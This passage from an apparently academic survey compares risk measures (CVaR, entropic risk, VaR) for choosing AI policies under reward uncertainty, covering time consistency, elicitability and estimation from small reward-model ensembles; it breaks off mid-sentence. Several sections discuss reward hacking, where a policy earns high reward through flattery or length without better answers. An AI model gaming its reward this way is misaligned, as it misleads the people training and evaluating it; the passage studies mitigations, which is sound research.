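Evidence sometimes fixes the unit, but only under certain assumptions. In the usual model of a fallible demonstrator, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's long-run return minus the best action's, and β measures the demonstrator's reliability. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the data determine the unit only if β is known. A demonstrator who never makes mistakes gives no information about the unit.

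Comparisons have a similar limit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards determines how often people choose the higher-scoring response, so reward models trained on the same comparisons should have roughly the same unit. But that unit measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. The gap is 4.6 points if 99% of people reject a response because of a clumsy sentence, but only 0.4 points if 60% reject a medical answer because of a dangerous error that is hard to notice.

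### Normalising rewards

When reward models use different scales, developers often normalise the scores, shifting and stretching each model's scores to fit a common standard. Zou and colleagues do this separately for each prompt when DARC combines three reward models. Because the scales differ, they also report results only as differences from the baseline within each reward model.

Normalising can create new problems. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 5.00 and 5.01, and another scores them 9 and 1. If we rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, the answers tie, because the first model's tiny preference now counts as much as the second model's strong one.

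The same method applied to the running example gives each reward function's best policy 1 and its worst policy 0.

| Policy | Under each of R1 to R8 | Under R9 | Under R10 | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Steady | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |

Bold now ranks first under CVaR as well as the mean. The policies differ by as much as 44 points under R10 and only 8 under R1, but normalising treats these differences as equal. The result also depends on which policies are compared. Adding one that earns −388 under R1 to R9 and −40 under R10 makes the normalised rewards of the other three almost identical under R1 to R9. Their means become 0.90 for Bold, 0.97 for Middling and 0.98 for Steady, so adding a policy the agent would never choose makes it switch to Steady.

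Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how someone should act while unsure which moral theory is correct. If eating meat is a serious wrong under one theory and a harmless pleasure under another, averaging the two requires a common scale, which neither theory provides. Some philosophers propose rescaling the theories so that each has the same range or variance of values across the available options, arguing that this treats the theories equally. Critics reply that more really is at stake under some theories than under others, and that the available options shouldn't affect how theories compare. Acting only on the most probable theory avoids the comparison, but it ignores even a 49% chance of a grave wrong.

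Another approach is to give one outcome the same value under every reward function, but the decision can then depend on which outcome is chosen. Suppose crossing the red floor once lets the robot clean one more carpet cell, and crossing is equally likely to be as bad as leaving 0.1 or 10 cells dirty. If a clean cell is always worth 1, the average harm from crossing is 5.05, so the robot should not cross. If the harm from crossing is always 1 instead, a clean cell is worth either 10 or 0.1, which also averages 5.05, so the robot should cross.

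The first choice is better here because the robot's doubt is about the floor. The owner cares about the carpet equally whether or not the floor is delicate, so a clean cell is a stable unit. Reward functions that describe one person's wishes will often share such a unit, but moral theories and reward models learned from people with different values may not.

When no unit is defensible, an agent can still use rules that depend only on whether a policy beats the baseline, not by how much. For example, it can choose the policy with the highest probability of doing better. With Steady as the baseline, it would choose Bold, which has a 90% chance of doing better, compared with 80% for Middling. Like VaR, this rule ignores how large the losses are. Under a stricter rule, the agent switches only if the new policy is better under every reward function, so it stays with Steady.

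## Does the choice survive learning more about the reward?

So far the agent has scored each policy once, using the evidence it had at the start. If it keeps learning, it can score the policies again, and the new scores may conflict with the old ones. A score is time consistent if it avoids one kind of conflict: when the agent will prefer policy P to policy Q whatever it learns next, it already prefers P now.

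Time consistency rules out only the reversals that an agent can predict before it receives new information. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) offers a informal test of whether new information can change the agent's mind about how risky something is. Taken literally, this test is too strict, because even a risk-neutral agent abandons Bold when it learns that R10 is correct.

CVaR allows such reversals. Suppose four reward functions, R1 to R4, are equally likely and α = 0.5. Before acting, the agent will learn from a signal whether the correct reward function is in {R1, R2} or {R3, R4}.

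| | P | Q |
|---|---:|---:|
| Return under R1 | 4 | 3 |
| Return under R2 | 4 | 9 |
| Return under R3 | 1 | 0 |
| Return under R4 | 1 | 9 |
| CVaR after learning "R1 or R2" | 4 | 3 |
| CVaR after learning "R3 or R4" | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR before the signal | 1 | 1.5 |

P scores higher after either signal, but Q scores higher beforehand. At that point, the worst half of P's profile is R3 and R4, where it earns 1, and the worst half of Q's is R1 and R3, where it earns 3 and 0.

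This inconsistency can make the agent avoid free information. Without the signal, it follows Q, which scores 1.5. It knows that the signal would lead it to follow P, which scores only 1 by its present standards. It would therefore give up to 0.5 to stay ignorant, which a risk-neutral agent would never do.

### Why exponential weights avoid the reversal

Entropic risk ranks policies by the average of exp(−θX), where lower is better. The agent can calculate this average in two stages, first within each signal s and then across signals:

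E[exp(−θX)] = Σₛ P(s) E[exp(−θX) | s].

If P has the lower average after every signal, it also has the lower average overall. At θ = 1, P beats Q by 4 to 3.69 after the first signal, by 1 to 0.69 after the second, and by 1.64 to 1.34 before any signal. The same argument works for the mean and for any other expected utility, so an agent that accepts the independence axiom won't prefer Q beforehand if it would prefer P after every signal.

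θ has to stay constant, however. A designer might want to lower it as the agent gains experience, and Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, suggest an agent that adapts its own risk parameter over time. According to *Dynamic risk measures*, a weaker property survives if θ only falls: a policy that will score below zero whatever the agent learns already scores below zero. The agent's preference between two policies can still reverse.

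Return profiles are another source of inconsistency. The two-stage calculation works when the signal sorts the reward functions into groups, but human feedback is partly noise, and a return profile averages over that noise before the exponential is applied. In the extreme case, the signal is all noise, like a coin toss. In an earlier example, two policies each scored 3.8 at θ = 0.1, while a coin toss between them scored 5. If the agent can also choose a certain 4, it prefers the coin toss beforehand but the certain 4 after either result. Applying the exponential to each actual outcome, noise included, would remove the inconsistency, but it would also make the agent averse to ordinary bad luck.

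### How few scores are consistent

*Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) proves that entropic risk is almost the only time-consistent option. Among scores that satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance, depend only on the distribution of returns, and always count a possible loss against a policy that offers no possible gain, the time-consistent ones are exactly the entropic scores, including the mean and the worst case as limits. Negative values of θ, which make the agent seek risk, also qualify. The only coherent scores among them are the mean and the worst case, so CVaR is not time-consistent for any α strictly between 0 and 1, and neither is any other spectral measure between those two extremes. Without translation invariance, and with some continuity conditions, the agent must maximise the expected value of some utility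 function.

The theorem assumes new continuous randomness at every date. A list of ten reward functions doesn't provide this, so other consistent scores may exist for a particular list and sequence of signals. A designer who wants a single rule for every reward distribution and every signal can't rely on that exception.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that two rounds of news are enough for the result. They also identify law invariance as the demanding assumption, because it requires two policies with the same distribution of returns to score the same, even if the agent will learn one return tomorrow and the other only at the end. If the score can depend on when the agent learns the return, many more consistent scores become possible. Under some technical conditions, all of these scores apply a law-invariant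 measure to each round of news, working backwards from the last.

A designer who wants to keep CVaR must therefore hold the agent to its first plan, reapply CVaR at each step, or give the agent extra information to carry along.

### Keeping to the first plan

An agent that commits chooses its whole plan at the start, including what to do after each signal. In the example, the best plan without randomising is to follow P after "R1 or R2" and Q after "R3 or R4". Its return profile is (4, 4, 0, 9), so its CVaR is 2. This is higher than the CVaR of either policy alone, so the signal is now worth having. But after "R3 or R4" the plan requires Q, which then has a CVaR of 0, while P has a CVaR of 1. An agent that scores its options again will therefore switch to P.

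Commitment is less arbitrary than it looks, because a committed agent that can randomise behaves like a risk-neutral agent with a pessimistic prior. In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary changes the probabilities of the reward functions to lower the policy's mean. If the agent can randomise, there is a fixed set of altered probabilities under which the plan with the best CVaR also maximises the mean. These probabilities act as the agent's prior. The agent applies its caution only once, in this prior, and then updates by Bayes' rule as signals arrive. Where options tie under the altered probabilities, the plan determines how to mix them.

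Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show how much an agent's caution may have to change later for it to keep to its plan. In their example, the risk comes from chance events and α is 0.1. At the start, one plan has a CVaR of 0.7 and another has a CVaR of 0. With probability 0.1, the agent reaches a second decision, where continuing the first plan has a CVaR of −2 and switching has a CVaR of 0. To continue, the agent must become risk-neutral at that point by raising α to 1, because the cases in which it reaches the second decision already make up the entire original 10% tail. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that the right sequence of α levels is generally difficult to work out.

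### Applying the measure at every step

Another option is a nested risk measure, where the agent applies the measure to what will follow each signal, then applies it again to the resulting scores. In the example, P's scores after the two signals are 4 and 1, and Q's are 3 and 0. The CVaR of each pair is its lower number, so P scores 1 and Q scores 0 before the signal, and the agent prefers P both before and after it.

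Nested CVaR can become more cautious when the same information arrives in more stages. Suppose a policy earns 0 under one of 32 equally likely reward functions and 100 under the others. Its ordinary CVaR at α = 0.5 is 93.75. If the agent will learn the correct reward function from five yes-or-no answers, one at a time, each halving the list, nested CVaR takes the lower of two values at every stage and gives the policy a score of 0. If all five answers arrive together, the score is 93.75 again.

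Gagne and Dayan describe a nested agent with α = 0.1 that accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. *RA-PbRL* (2024), which studies learning from people's comparisons, gives two example policies with the same distribution of total reward. Both have an ordinary CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. A person who compared the policies by their total rewards would have no reason to prefer either, so the comparison data would not support the difference in nested CVaR.

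When rewards are uncertain, nesting can also fail to account for errors cancelling out, as happens with the step-by-step objective in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a robot crosses 100 different floors once each, and its belief about each floor's reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, applying 5% CVaR to the total return subtracts about 21 points from the mean, while applying it at every step subtracts about 206. The two agree only if a single error affects all the floors equally.

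### Carrying extra state

Planners usually rely on dynamic programming, which finds the best action at the last stage and works backwards. This is easy for the mean, but under CVaR the planner has to track additional information.

For risk from chance events, a planner can track either the reward earned so far or the current tail level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) confirm in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that tracking the reward works, but the reward can take infinitely many values and has no natural limits, which makes planning slow. The tail level comes from CVaR's dual form and always lies between 0 and 1. If the adversary doubles the probability of a signal, the tail level after that signal doubles too. A planner can divide the range of levels into a grid and find the best action at each grid point.

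This second method can fail to find the best CVaR policy, however fine the grid is. Researchers believed otherwise for years, until Hau and colleagues found a counterexample. The method correctly calculates the CVaR of a given policy, and a similar method works for VaR. But when it searches for the best CVaR policy, it lets the agent choose its actions after seeing how the adversary has changed the probabilities, whereas a real agent has to choose its plan first. For P and Q, the method gives a score of about 2.31, while the best plan without randomising scores 2.

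*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the failure as a contradiction between levels and actions. In the counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent is equally likely to reach either of two states. In the first state, the method's policy takes one action if the level is at most 0.5 and another if it is higher. The method assumes that the level stays at 0.5, so the agent takes the first action. But then the worst half of the outcomes comes entirely from the first state, so the level there should have been 1. At that level, the policy would have chosen the other action. No set of levels both leads to the policy's actions and matches the outcomes of those actions, and the method reports a score that is too high.

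Godbout and Durand also use this example to show that one policy of this kind can't serve every user. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in the first state, yet each requires a different action there. They recommend solving the problem separately for the starting level the user wants.

The first difficulty is less serious for return profiles, because they average over the agent's own coin tosses. If the agent follows Q with probability 3/8 after "R3 or R4", and P otherwise, its return profile becomes (4, 4, 0.625, 4) and the CVaR is 2.31, the value the method predicted. Hau and colleagues also allow randomising, but they count the coin toss as part of the outcome, so it can't provide this hedge. The planner still has to find the right mixture, since P and Q tie at the level the method assigns.

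### Fixed and changing reward distributions

If the agent can't learn about the reward while it acts, it loses nothing by committing to a policy. This is true of BROIL, because its reward distribution stays fixed once planning starts.

Such an agent can still contradict itself if it replans and scores only its future returns. Suppose its work so far has a return of 10 under R1 and 0 under R2. Its next task can be A, which adds 0 under R1 and 3 under R2, or B, which adds 2 under both. A worst-case rule that scores only future returns picks B, because B's minimum is 2 and A's is 0. If the rule includes past returns, it picks A, because A's minimum total is 3 and B's is 2. Past returns act like the arbitrary constants discussed earlier, which can differ between reward functions, so the agent should either keep a record of them or follow its original policy.

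Rigter's *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) separates the same two situations for uncertain environments. In one, the agent has a fixed set of candidate environments and can't learn which is correct. In the other, called a Bayes-adaptive problem, the agent updates its beliefs as it acts. The planner treats those beliefs as part of the agent's state, which lets the agent plan for what it might learn. Rigter's objective is the CVaR of the actual return, so it accounts for both chance and uncertainty about the environment. Hau and colleagues point out that this line of work extended the tail-level method to Bayesian problems without proof.

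Eriksson and Dimitrakakis take a simpler approach, and their objective is much closer to the score of a return profile. They calculate a policy's expected return under each candidate environment and its rewards, then apply entropic risk to the results. In one of their algorithms, the agent commits to a policy for one episode, updates its beliefs from what happened, and plans again.

### How caution fades as data arrive

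A cautious score usually moves closer to the mean as the agent learns, even when α and θ stay fixed. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for nested CVaR. With N observations, the score underestimates a policy's true value by an average amount proportional to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the average underestimate. Using a smaller tail makes the underestimate larger. The proof covers unknown dynamics with known rewards, and each plan treats the current posterior as fixed instead of anticipating further learning.

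The same rate applies to a return profile if the agent's belief is Gaussian and its standard deviation shrinks like 1/√N. CVaR's penalty then also shrinks like 1/√N, while entropic risk's penalty depends on the variance and shrinks like 1/N. If the mean return of the shortcut across the red floor stays the same, the cleaning robot switches from the longer route to the shortcut once it has about 7.5 times as much evidence under CVaR at 5%, or about 2.7 times as much under entropic risk with θ = 1.

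The robot may never get that evidence. The proof assumes that observations of every action the policy takes keep accumulating, but a robot that avoids the red floor learns nothing about it by cleaning elsewhere. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis likewise conclude that risk-averse policies explore less, although in their grid experiment the cautious and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. When the reward function is uncertain, the robot can ask its owner about the floor without crossing it, which may not be an option when the dynamics are uncertain.

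An agent can also lose its caution when it shouldn't. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis note that their cautious policy is guaranteed to match the risk-neutral one only when the agent's beliefs concentrate on the true model. If none of the candidate reward functions is correct, more data can still concentrate the posterior on one of them. Every score in this comparison then approaches the return under that wrong reward function, and the agent pursues that return without caution.

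## Can the risk score be estimated and checked from an ensemble of reward models?

The comparison so far assumes the reward distribution is known, but someone training a language model usually has only three to ten reward models and must estimate the risk score from those. The estimate may be poor because so few models provide little information about the tail, or because they all make the same mistake. Forecasters deal with similar problems by checking their predictions against what happens, and some risk measures are easier to check than others.

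### Grading a forecast

Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if there is a loss function whose average only the correct forecast minimises. The mean is elicitable because squared error is such a loss function. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) shows that a forecast that misses the mean by d has an average squared error exactly d² higher than a forecast equal to the mean.

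For a quantile, the right loss function is the pinball loss. If the forecast is q and the outcome is x, the loss is

- α(x − q) if x is at or above q
- (1 − α)(q − x) if x is below q.

At α = 0.2, missing by 5 costs 1 if the outcome is above the forecast and 4 if it is below. Raising q by a small amount ε adds (1 − α)ε to the loss when the outcome is below q and saves αε otherwise, so the average loss changes by

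[P(X < q) − α]ε.

Raising the forecast therefore pays until the probability of an outcome below it reaches α, which happens at the quantile.

VaR is a quantile, so it is elicitable as long as the quantile is unique. Middling's quantile at α = 0.2 is not unique. Every forecast from 1 to 8 has the same average pinball loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between conventions. This problem is common with ensembles, because a short list of n distinct, equally likely returns has an ambiguous quantile at α = 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n.

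Entropic risk is elicitable too. One loss function that works for a forecast s is

exp(θ(s − x)) − θs.

Raising s by a small ε changes the average loss by about θ(exp(θs) E[exp(−θX)] − 1)ε, which is zero only when s is the entropic score. The score's elicitability also follows from a more general result, the revelation principle, by which any one-to-one function of an elicitable quantity is elicitable. The entropic score is a one-to-one function of the mean of exp(−θX), and means are elicitable.

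### CVaR needs a companion

CVaR is not elicitable, as an earlier example shows. One option always returned −1, while another returned 0 with probability 0.75 and −2 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of −1 at α = 0.5. If CVaR were elicitable, a fair coin toss between them would also have a CVaR of −1, but its CVaR is −1.25.

Suppose there were a loss function for which the correct CVaR forecast always had the lowest average loss. A forecast of −1 would then have a lower average loss than −1.25 for each of the two options. The average loss for the coin toss is halfway between the average losses for the two options, so −1 would have the lower average loss there too. But the correct forecast for the coin toss is −1.25, so no such loss function exists. In general, if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, any mixture of them must also have that value, a property called convex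 level sets.

Variance fails the same test, but statisticians have long known that the mean and variance are elicitable as a pair. That case is easy, because the pair contains the same information as the averages of X and X². Some researchers conjectured that no other kind of case existed. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, disproved this by showing that VaR and CVaR are elicitable together. If v is the forecast of VaR and e is the forecast of CVaR, one loss function in their family is

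exp(e) × [e − 1 − v + (v − x)₊/α].

For any e, the average loss is lowest when v maximises v − E[(v − X)₊]/α. This is the formula for CVaR given earlier, with v as the target, so the best v is the VaR and the maximum is the true CVaR, C. The average loss is then exp(e)(e − 1 − C), which is lowest when e = C.

The result extends to any spectral measure that mixes CVaRs at a finite number of levels, if the forecaster also predicts the corresponding quantiles. For example, BROIL's mixture of the mean and one CVaR is part of an elicitable set of three numbers. The result does not cover smooth weightings such as the dual power spectrum, which mix CVaRs at infinitely many levels.

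| Score | Elicitable alone? | What else to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | – |
| VaR | Yes, if the quantile is unique | – |
| Entropic risk | Yes | – |
| CVaR | No | VaR at the same level |
| BROIL's mixture | No | VaR and the mean |
| Mean − λ × variance | No | The mean |

Some statisticians want a score that is both coherent and elicitable, and propose the expectile, the forecast that minimises squared error when errors on one side count more than errors on the other. If shortfalls count nine times as much as gains, Bold scores −14, Middling 1.8 and Steady 4. Emmer and colleagues don't think the evidence justifies replacing CVaR with expectiles everywhere. Expectiles lack comonotone additivity, so combining two policies that fail under the same reward functions can improve the score. Emmer and colleagues point out that a forecaster can instead test CVaR in two steps, first checking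 the VaR and then the average beyond it. They also suggest testing four quantiles in place of CVaR.

### There is only one true reward function

Banks care about elicitability because they see a new return every day. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, distinguish two ways a regulator can use those returns. The regulator can test whether a bank's forecasts are correct, even if the risk measure isn't elicitable, or compare two forecasting methods by their average losses, which requires an elicitable measure.

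The second test can reveal problems that the first misses. Fissler and colleagues simulated two forecasters, one who used each day's information about the expected return and one who used only the long-run distribution. Traditional tests tended to accept the second forecaster, even though the first was better. An ensemble could likewise have the right amount of spread on average without showing which responses are risky.

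A return profile can't be checked against a series of outcomes, because only one reward function is correct and nobody observes it directly. A developer can still fit a quantile to the ensemble with the pinball loss, but the result is only the ensemble's own quantile. If all ten reward models overrate flattery, the fit will not reveal the error.

Elicitability is still useful here if several people rate each response. Their ratings are repeated outcomes, so the pinball loss can test a prediction of, say, the cutoff for the lowest 10% of ratings. This measures how much people disagree, but not how likely it is that the reward model is wrong about all of them.

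A single reward function also affects people's choices between thousands of pairs of responses, so a developer can hold back some of these comparisons to test an ensemble. But one comparison per pair tests only the ensemble's average prediction, not its spread. Suppose every member of one ensemble gives response y a 70% chance of winning, while half the members of another give it 50% and the other half 90%. Both ensembles predict that y wins 70% of the time.

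Asking two people about each pair distinguishes the two ensembles. The first predicts that both people choose y in 49% of cases, and the second predicts 53%. Detecting a gap this small takes roughly a thousand pairs, and the errors on different pairs must be unrelated. If the same misunderstanding affects every pair, a thousand pairs provide little more evidence about it than one pair does.

The training labels can also lack the information such a test needs. Hahami and colleagues note that the usual Bradley–Terry training treats a preference held with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99%, because both get the same label. They recommend recording the rater's confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

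Simulation is another source of outcomes. A developer can draw a "true" reward function from the prior, simulate a demonstrator who follows it, calculate the posterior and check whether the policy's true return is below the predicted 5% quantile. Over many repetitions, this should happen 5% of the time. This test can reveal mistakes in the calculation, but not whether real people behave like the simulated demonstrator.

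Elicitability therefore matters most when someone trains a reward model to predict quantiles directly. It is a weak reason to prefer VaR to CVaR for scoring a return profile, because a developer who has a list of returns and their probabilities can calculate the CVaR with arithmetic alone, and neither score can be used to check whether the list is right.

### Five models can't show a 1% tail

With K equally weighted reward models and α no larger than 1/K, the tail contains only the model that gives the policy its lowest return, so the CVaR equals that return. A developer with five models therefore gets the same CVaR for a 20% tail as for a 1% tail.

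Assuming a shape for the distribution gives different CVaRs at 20% and 1%. If returns are Gaussian, these are 1.40 and 2.67 standard deviations below the mean, respectively. But the difference comes entirely from the assumption, and five models provide almost no evidence about whether the 1% tail is Gaussian.

The minimum also tends to be too high, even as an estimate of the CVaR at α = 1/K. The table shows how many standard deviations the minimum and the CVaR each fall below the mean when returns are Gaussian.

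| Reward models, K | Lowest return, on average | True CVaR at α = 1/K |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.67 |

This bias arises because the formula for CVaR takes the maximum over a target σ. When the formula is applied to a sample, the maximizing σ can fit that sample's random variation, so the estimate is on average at least as high as the true CVaR. The same is true of every spectral measure, since each is a mixture of CVaRs. Hahami and colleagues show that the estimate of entropic risk is also biased upwards, and that the bias grows as the spread of rewards increases relative to β (which is 1/θ).

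Suppose a developer draws five reward functions independently from the distribution in the running example. There is a 59% chance that none of them is R10, in which case every estimated score is 12. The table compares each true score with the average estimate across samples of five, and bold type shows how large the bias can be.

| Score for Bold | True value | Average estimate from five draws |
|---|---:|---:|
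| Mean | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 12 | 7.8 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −14 | −9.3 |
| Spectral (dual power, n = 2) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | −17.5 | −3.4 |

The estimate of the mean is unbiased but unreliable, because it is 12 in most samples and 1.6 or lower in the rest. Among the cautious scores, only VaR's estimate is too low on average. It is exactly right in 92% of samples and −40 in the others. The estimate of the entropic score has the largest bias because that score depends most on the one reward function that a small sample usually misses.

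### How many draws are enough?

A simple bound limits the error in CVaR. Suppose that all returns lie within a range of width B and that the developer draws N reward functions independently. By a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the share of sampled returns at or below any given level differs from the true probability by at most

ε = √(log(2/δ) / (2N))

at every level at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The average shortfall below a target is the area under this cumulative distribution up to the target, so it is wrong by at most Bε. CVaR divides the shortfall by α, so its error is at most

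(B/α) √(log(2/δ) / (2N)).

For five reward models and α = 0.2, the bound on the error at 95% confidence is about 3B, which is useless because no error can exceed B. For 2,000 draws and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.61B, and reducing it to 0.1B would take about 74,000 draws.

The bound is so loose because it covers every possible distribution, including those with a rare and extreme loss. If returns are Gaussian, 2,000 draws are plenty. The standard error of the CVaR is then about 0.055 standard deviations of the return at α = 0.05 and 0.10 at α = 0.01, compared with 0.022 for the mean and 0.047 for VaR at α = 0.05. CVaR is therefore only slightly harder to estimate than VaR in this case, and the difficulty is mostly that few draws fall in the tail.

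BROIL's 2,000 draws put 100 reward functions in a 5% tail. Brown and colleagues could use so many because each reward function was a short list of numbers, whereas each member of a reward-model ensemble is a neural network that the developer has to train. With a Bayesian final layer, running the network once on a response gives a Gaussian distribution for its reward, so the developer can take as many draws as needed or use the exact formula for the risk score. More draws reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a wrong posterior.

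Estimating a variance instead of a tail doesn't avoid the problem. For Gaussian rewards, the relative error of a variance from K models is

√(2/(K − 1)).

Hahami and colleagues calculate that the standard error of a variance estimated from five reward models is about 71% of the true variance. It is 47% for ten models, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. With five models, the 95% range for the estimated variance runs from an eighth of the true variance to nearly three times the true variance. An optimiser that subtracts a variance penalty from each response's reward will tend to choose responses whose variance was underestimated by chance.

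### What ten reward models disagree about

Even a perfect estimate of an ensemble's spread is useful only if the spread reflects the right uncertainty. The ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained differed only because of randomness in training. The table gives the variance, across the ten models, of the score for the response people accepted and of the gap between that score and the rejected response's score. Scores run from 1 to 20.

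| Prompts | Accepted response, mean | Gap, mean | Accepted response, median | Gap, median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The raw scores vary across the ten models by similar amounts on all four sets of prompts, but the variation in the gaps depends on the type of prompt. The gap has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points on a typical reasoning prompt, compared with about 1.2 on an ordinary chat prompt. A cautious rule that uses raw scores would therefore treat reasoning answers as slightly more uncertain than chat answers, even though the models agree far more about how the reasoning answers compare.

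The models also disagree less about the gap on hard chat prompts than on ordinary ones. If disagreement measured the chance of a mistake, it should be higher on the hard prompts. The two responses to a hard prompt may be so similar that every model gives them nearly the same score. The variance could then be small even when it is unclear which response is better. For example, a gap of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves more doubt about which response is better than a gap of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Testing whether the models are overconfident would require comparing the variance with the size of the gap and with how often people agree with the ranking.

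### Do cautious rules beat the average?

In early experiments from 2023, Coste and colleagues found that taking the lowest reward in the ensemble or penalising variance reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without giving better answers. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, both when choosing among finished responses and when training a policy, although taking the lowest reward sometimes did worse than averaging.

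The variance penalty did worse in the simulations by Banerjee and colleagues described earlier. With 100 options, the risk of ending up no better than the starting policy was 19.0% without a penalty, 19.8% with λ = 0.1 and 33.0% with λ = 1. When the options were 16 real answers to a prompt, each equally likely under the reference policy, the risk was 29.2% without a penalty, 31.0% with λ = 0.1 and 23.5% with RAPO, which divides by the variance instead of subtracting it.

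A penalty can backfire like this because it lowers the score of every noisy option, including the good ones. Dividing by the variance moves an unreliable estimate towards the average, whether it was high or low. If noisy options are no worse than others, only dividing by the variance makes sense. A penalty is more useful when a response's reward is uncertain because the response is strange, and strange responses tend to be bad.

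These results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the ensemble's average reward. Banerjee and colleagues, in their training runs, subtracted it from a single model's reward and used the other models only to estimate the variance, so they did not test how much averaging helps by itself. If five models make independent errors, averaging their rewards reduces the variance of the error by 80%, even without a penalty.

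### Errors that every model shares

Averaging and caution both work poorly when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's error has two parts, one that is independent of the other models, with variance v², and one that all the models share, with variance s². The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it does not affect the spread across the ensemble. With K models, the spread indicates a variance of about v², but the variance of the average's error is

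s² + v²/K.

If v = 1 and s = 2, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1, while the ensemble's average has an error of 2.05 with five models and 2.00 with a hundred. A developer who applies the Gaussian formula for CVaR at 5% to the spread of the scores would subtract about 2.1 points, but the correct amount given the true uncertainty is about 4.2. Training more models in the same way barely helps, because it only makes the estimate of v more precise, and v doesn't measure the error of the average.

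Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this problem. Ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage of training, on general text) than when they differed only in the later training on human preferences. But even the more varied ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all their members sometimes had similar faults. If raters prefer flattering or longer answers, every model trained on their judgements can learn that preference, even if the models differ in other ways.

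A shared error affects all the scores in this comparison, including the worst case. If ten models all give a harmful response a high reward, their lowest reward is high too. The developer can discover such an error only with evidence from outside the ensemble, such as careful ratings by other people or a test with known answers.

### Intervals that held-out data can check

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses recorded scores instead of disagreement between models. It trains one reward model to predict a set of quantiles, then adjusts the model's intervals with conformal prediction so that they cover a chosen share of new cases. The procedure for 90% coverage is as follows.

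1. Train the model with the pinball loss, so that its quantiles divide the predicted distribution of rewards into equally likely bands. The median serves as the reward.
2. Set aside 20% of the training data for calibration.
3. For each response in the calibration data, find the narrowest block of neighbouring bands for each possible number of bands, and record how few bands are enough to include the actual score.
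4. Sort these counts and take the one at the 90% position. With 999 responses, this is the 900th smallest.
5. For a new response, use the narrowest block with that number of bands as the interval.

If new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data, at least 90% of their scores will fall inside their intervals. This holds even if the model's quantiles are inaccurate, though inaccurate quantiles make the intervals wider or less informative.

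The guarantee is an average over responses, and optimisation can break it. Suppose that 30 responses are equally good and each predicted reward has an independent Gaussian error. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. The response with the highest prediction has an error larger than this with probability

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Its true reward is therefore below its interval most of the time, even though 90% of all intervals contain the true reward. A policy in training also drifts towards kinds of response that the calibration data doesn't contain. The paper acknowledges that this shift may make its intervals less reliable.

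The intervals predict the scores recorded in a dataset, so they can't be used to detect mistakes in those scores. If the people who scored the responses all overrated confident answers, the intervals would still have 90% coverage. Predicting the score a response would have received is a narrower task than determining which reward function is correct.

The reported tests cover only prediction. Each method was evaluated on the half of the test responses for which its predictions were most certain. The table shows how much of the variation in those responses' scores the predictions explained (R², where 1 is perfect). The first row uses a random half because an ordinary reward model gives no measure of certainty.

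| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Conformal quantiles | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The conformal method had the best result on all three datasets, and the ensemble was only slightly better than the ordinary model. Each method selected its own half and made its own predictions, so a high figure could reflect better predictions, better selection of which ones to trust, or both. The abstract claims that the method reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no results from training a policy and leaves broader tests to future work.

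The proposed way of training a policy is interesting anyway, because it isn't a cautious score at all. Developers often generate several responses to a prompt and reward each one according to how far it is above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. In the paper's example, a long-winded response gets a reward of 20, which raises the group's average to 9. A good response with a reward of 8 then counts as slightly below average. The method multiplies each response's distance from the average by

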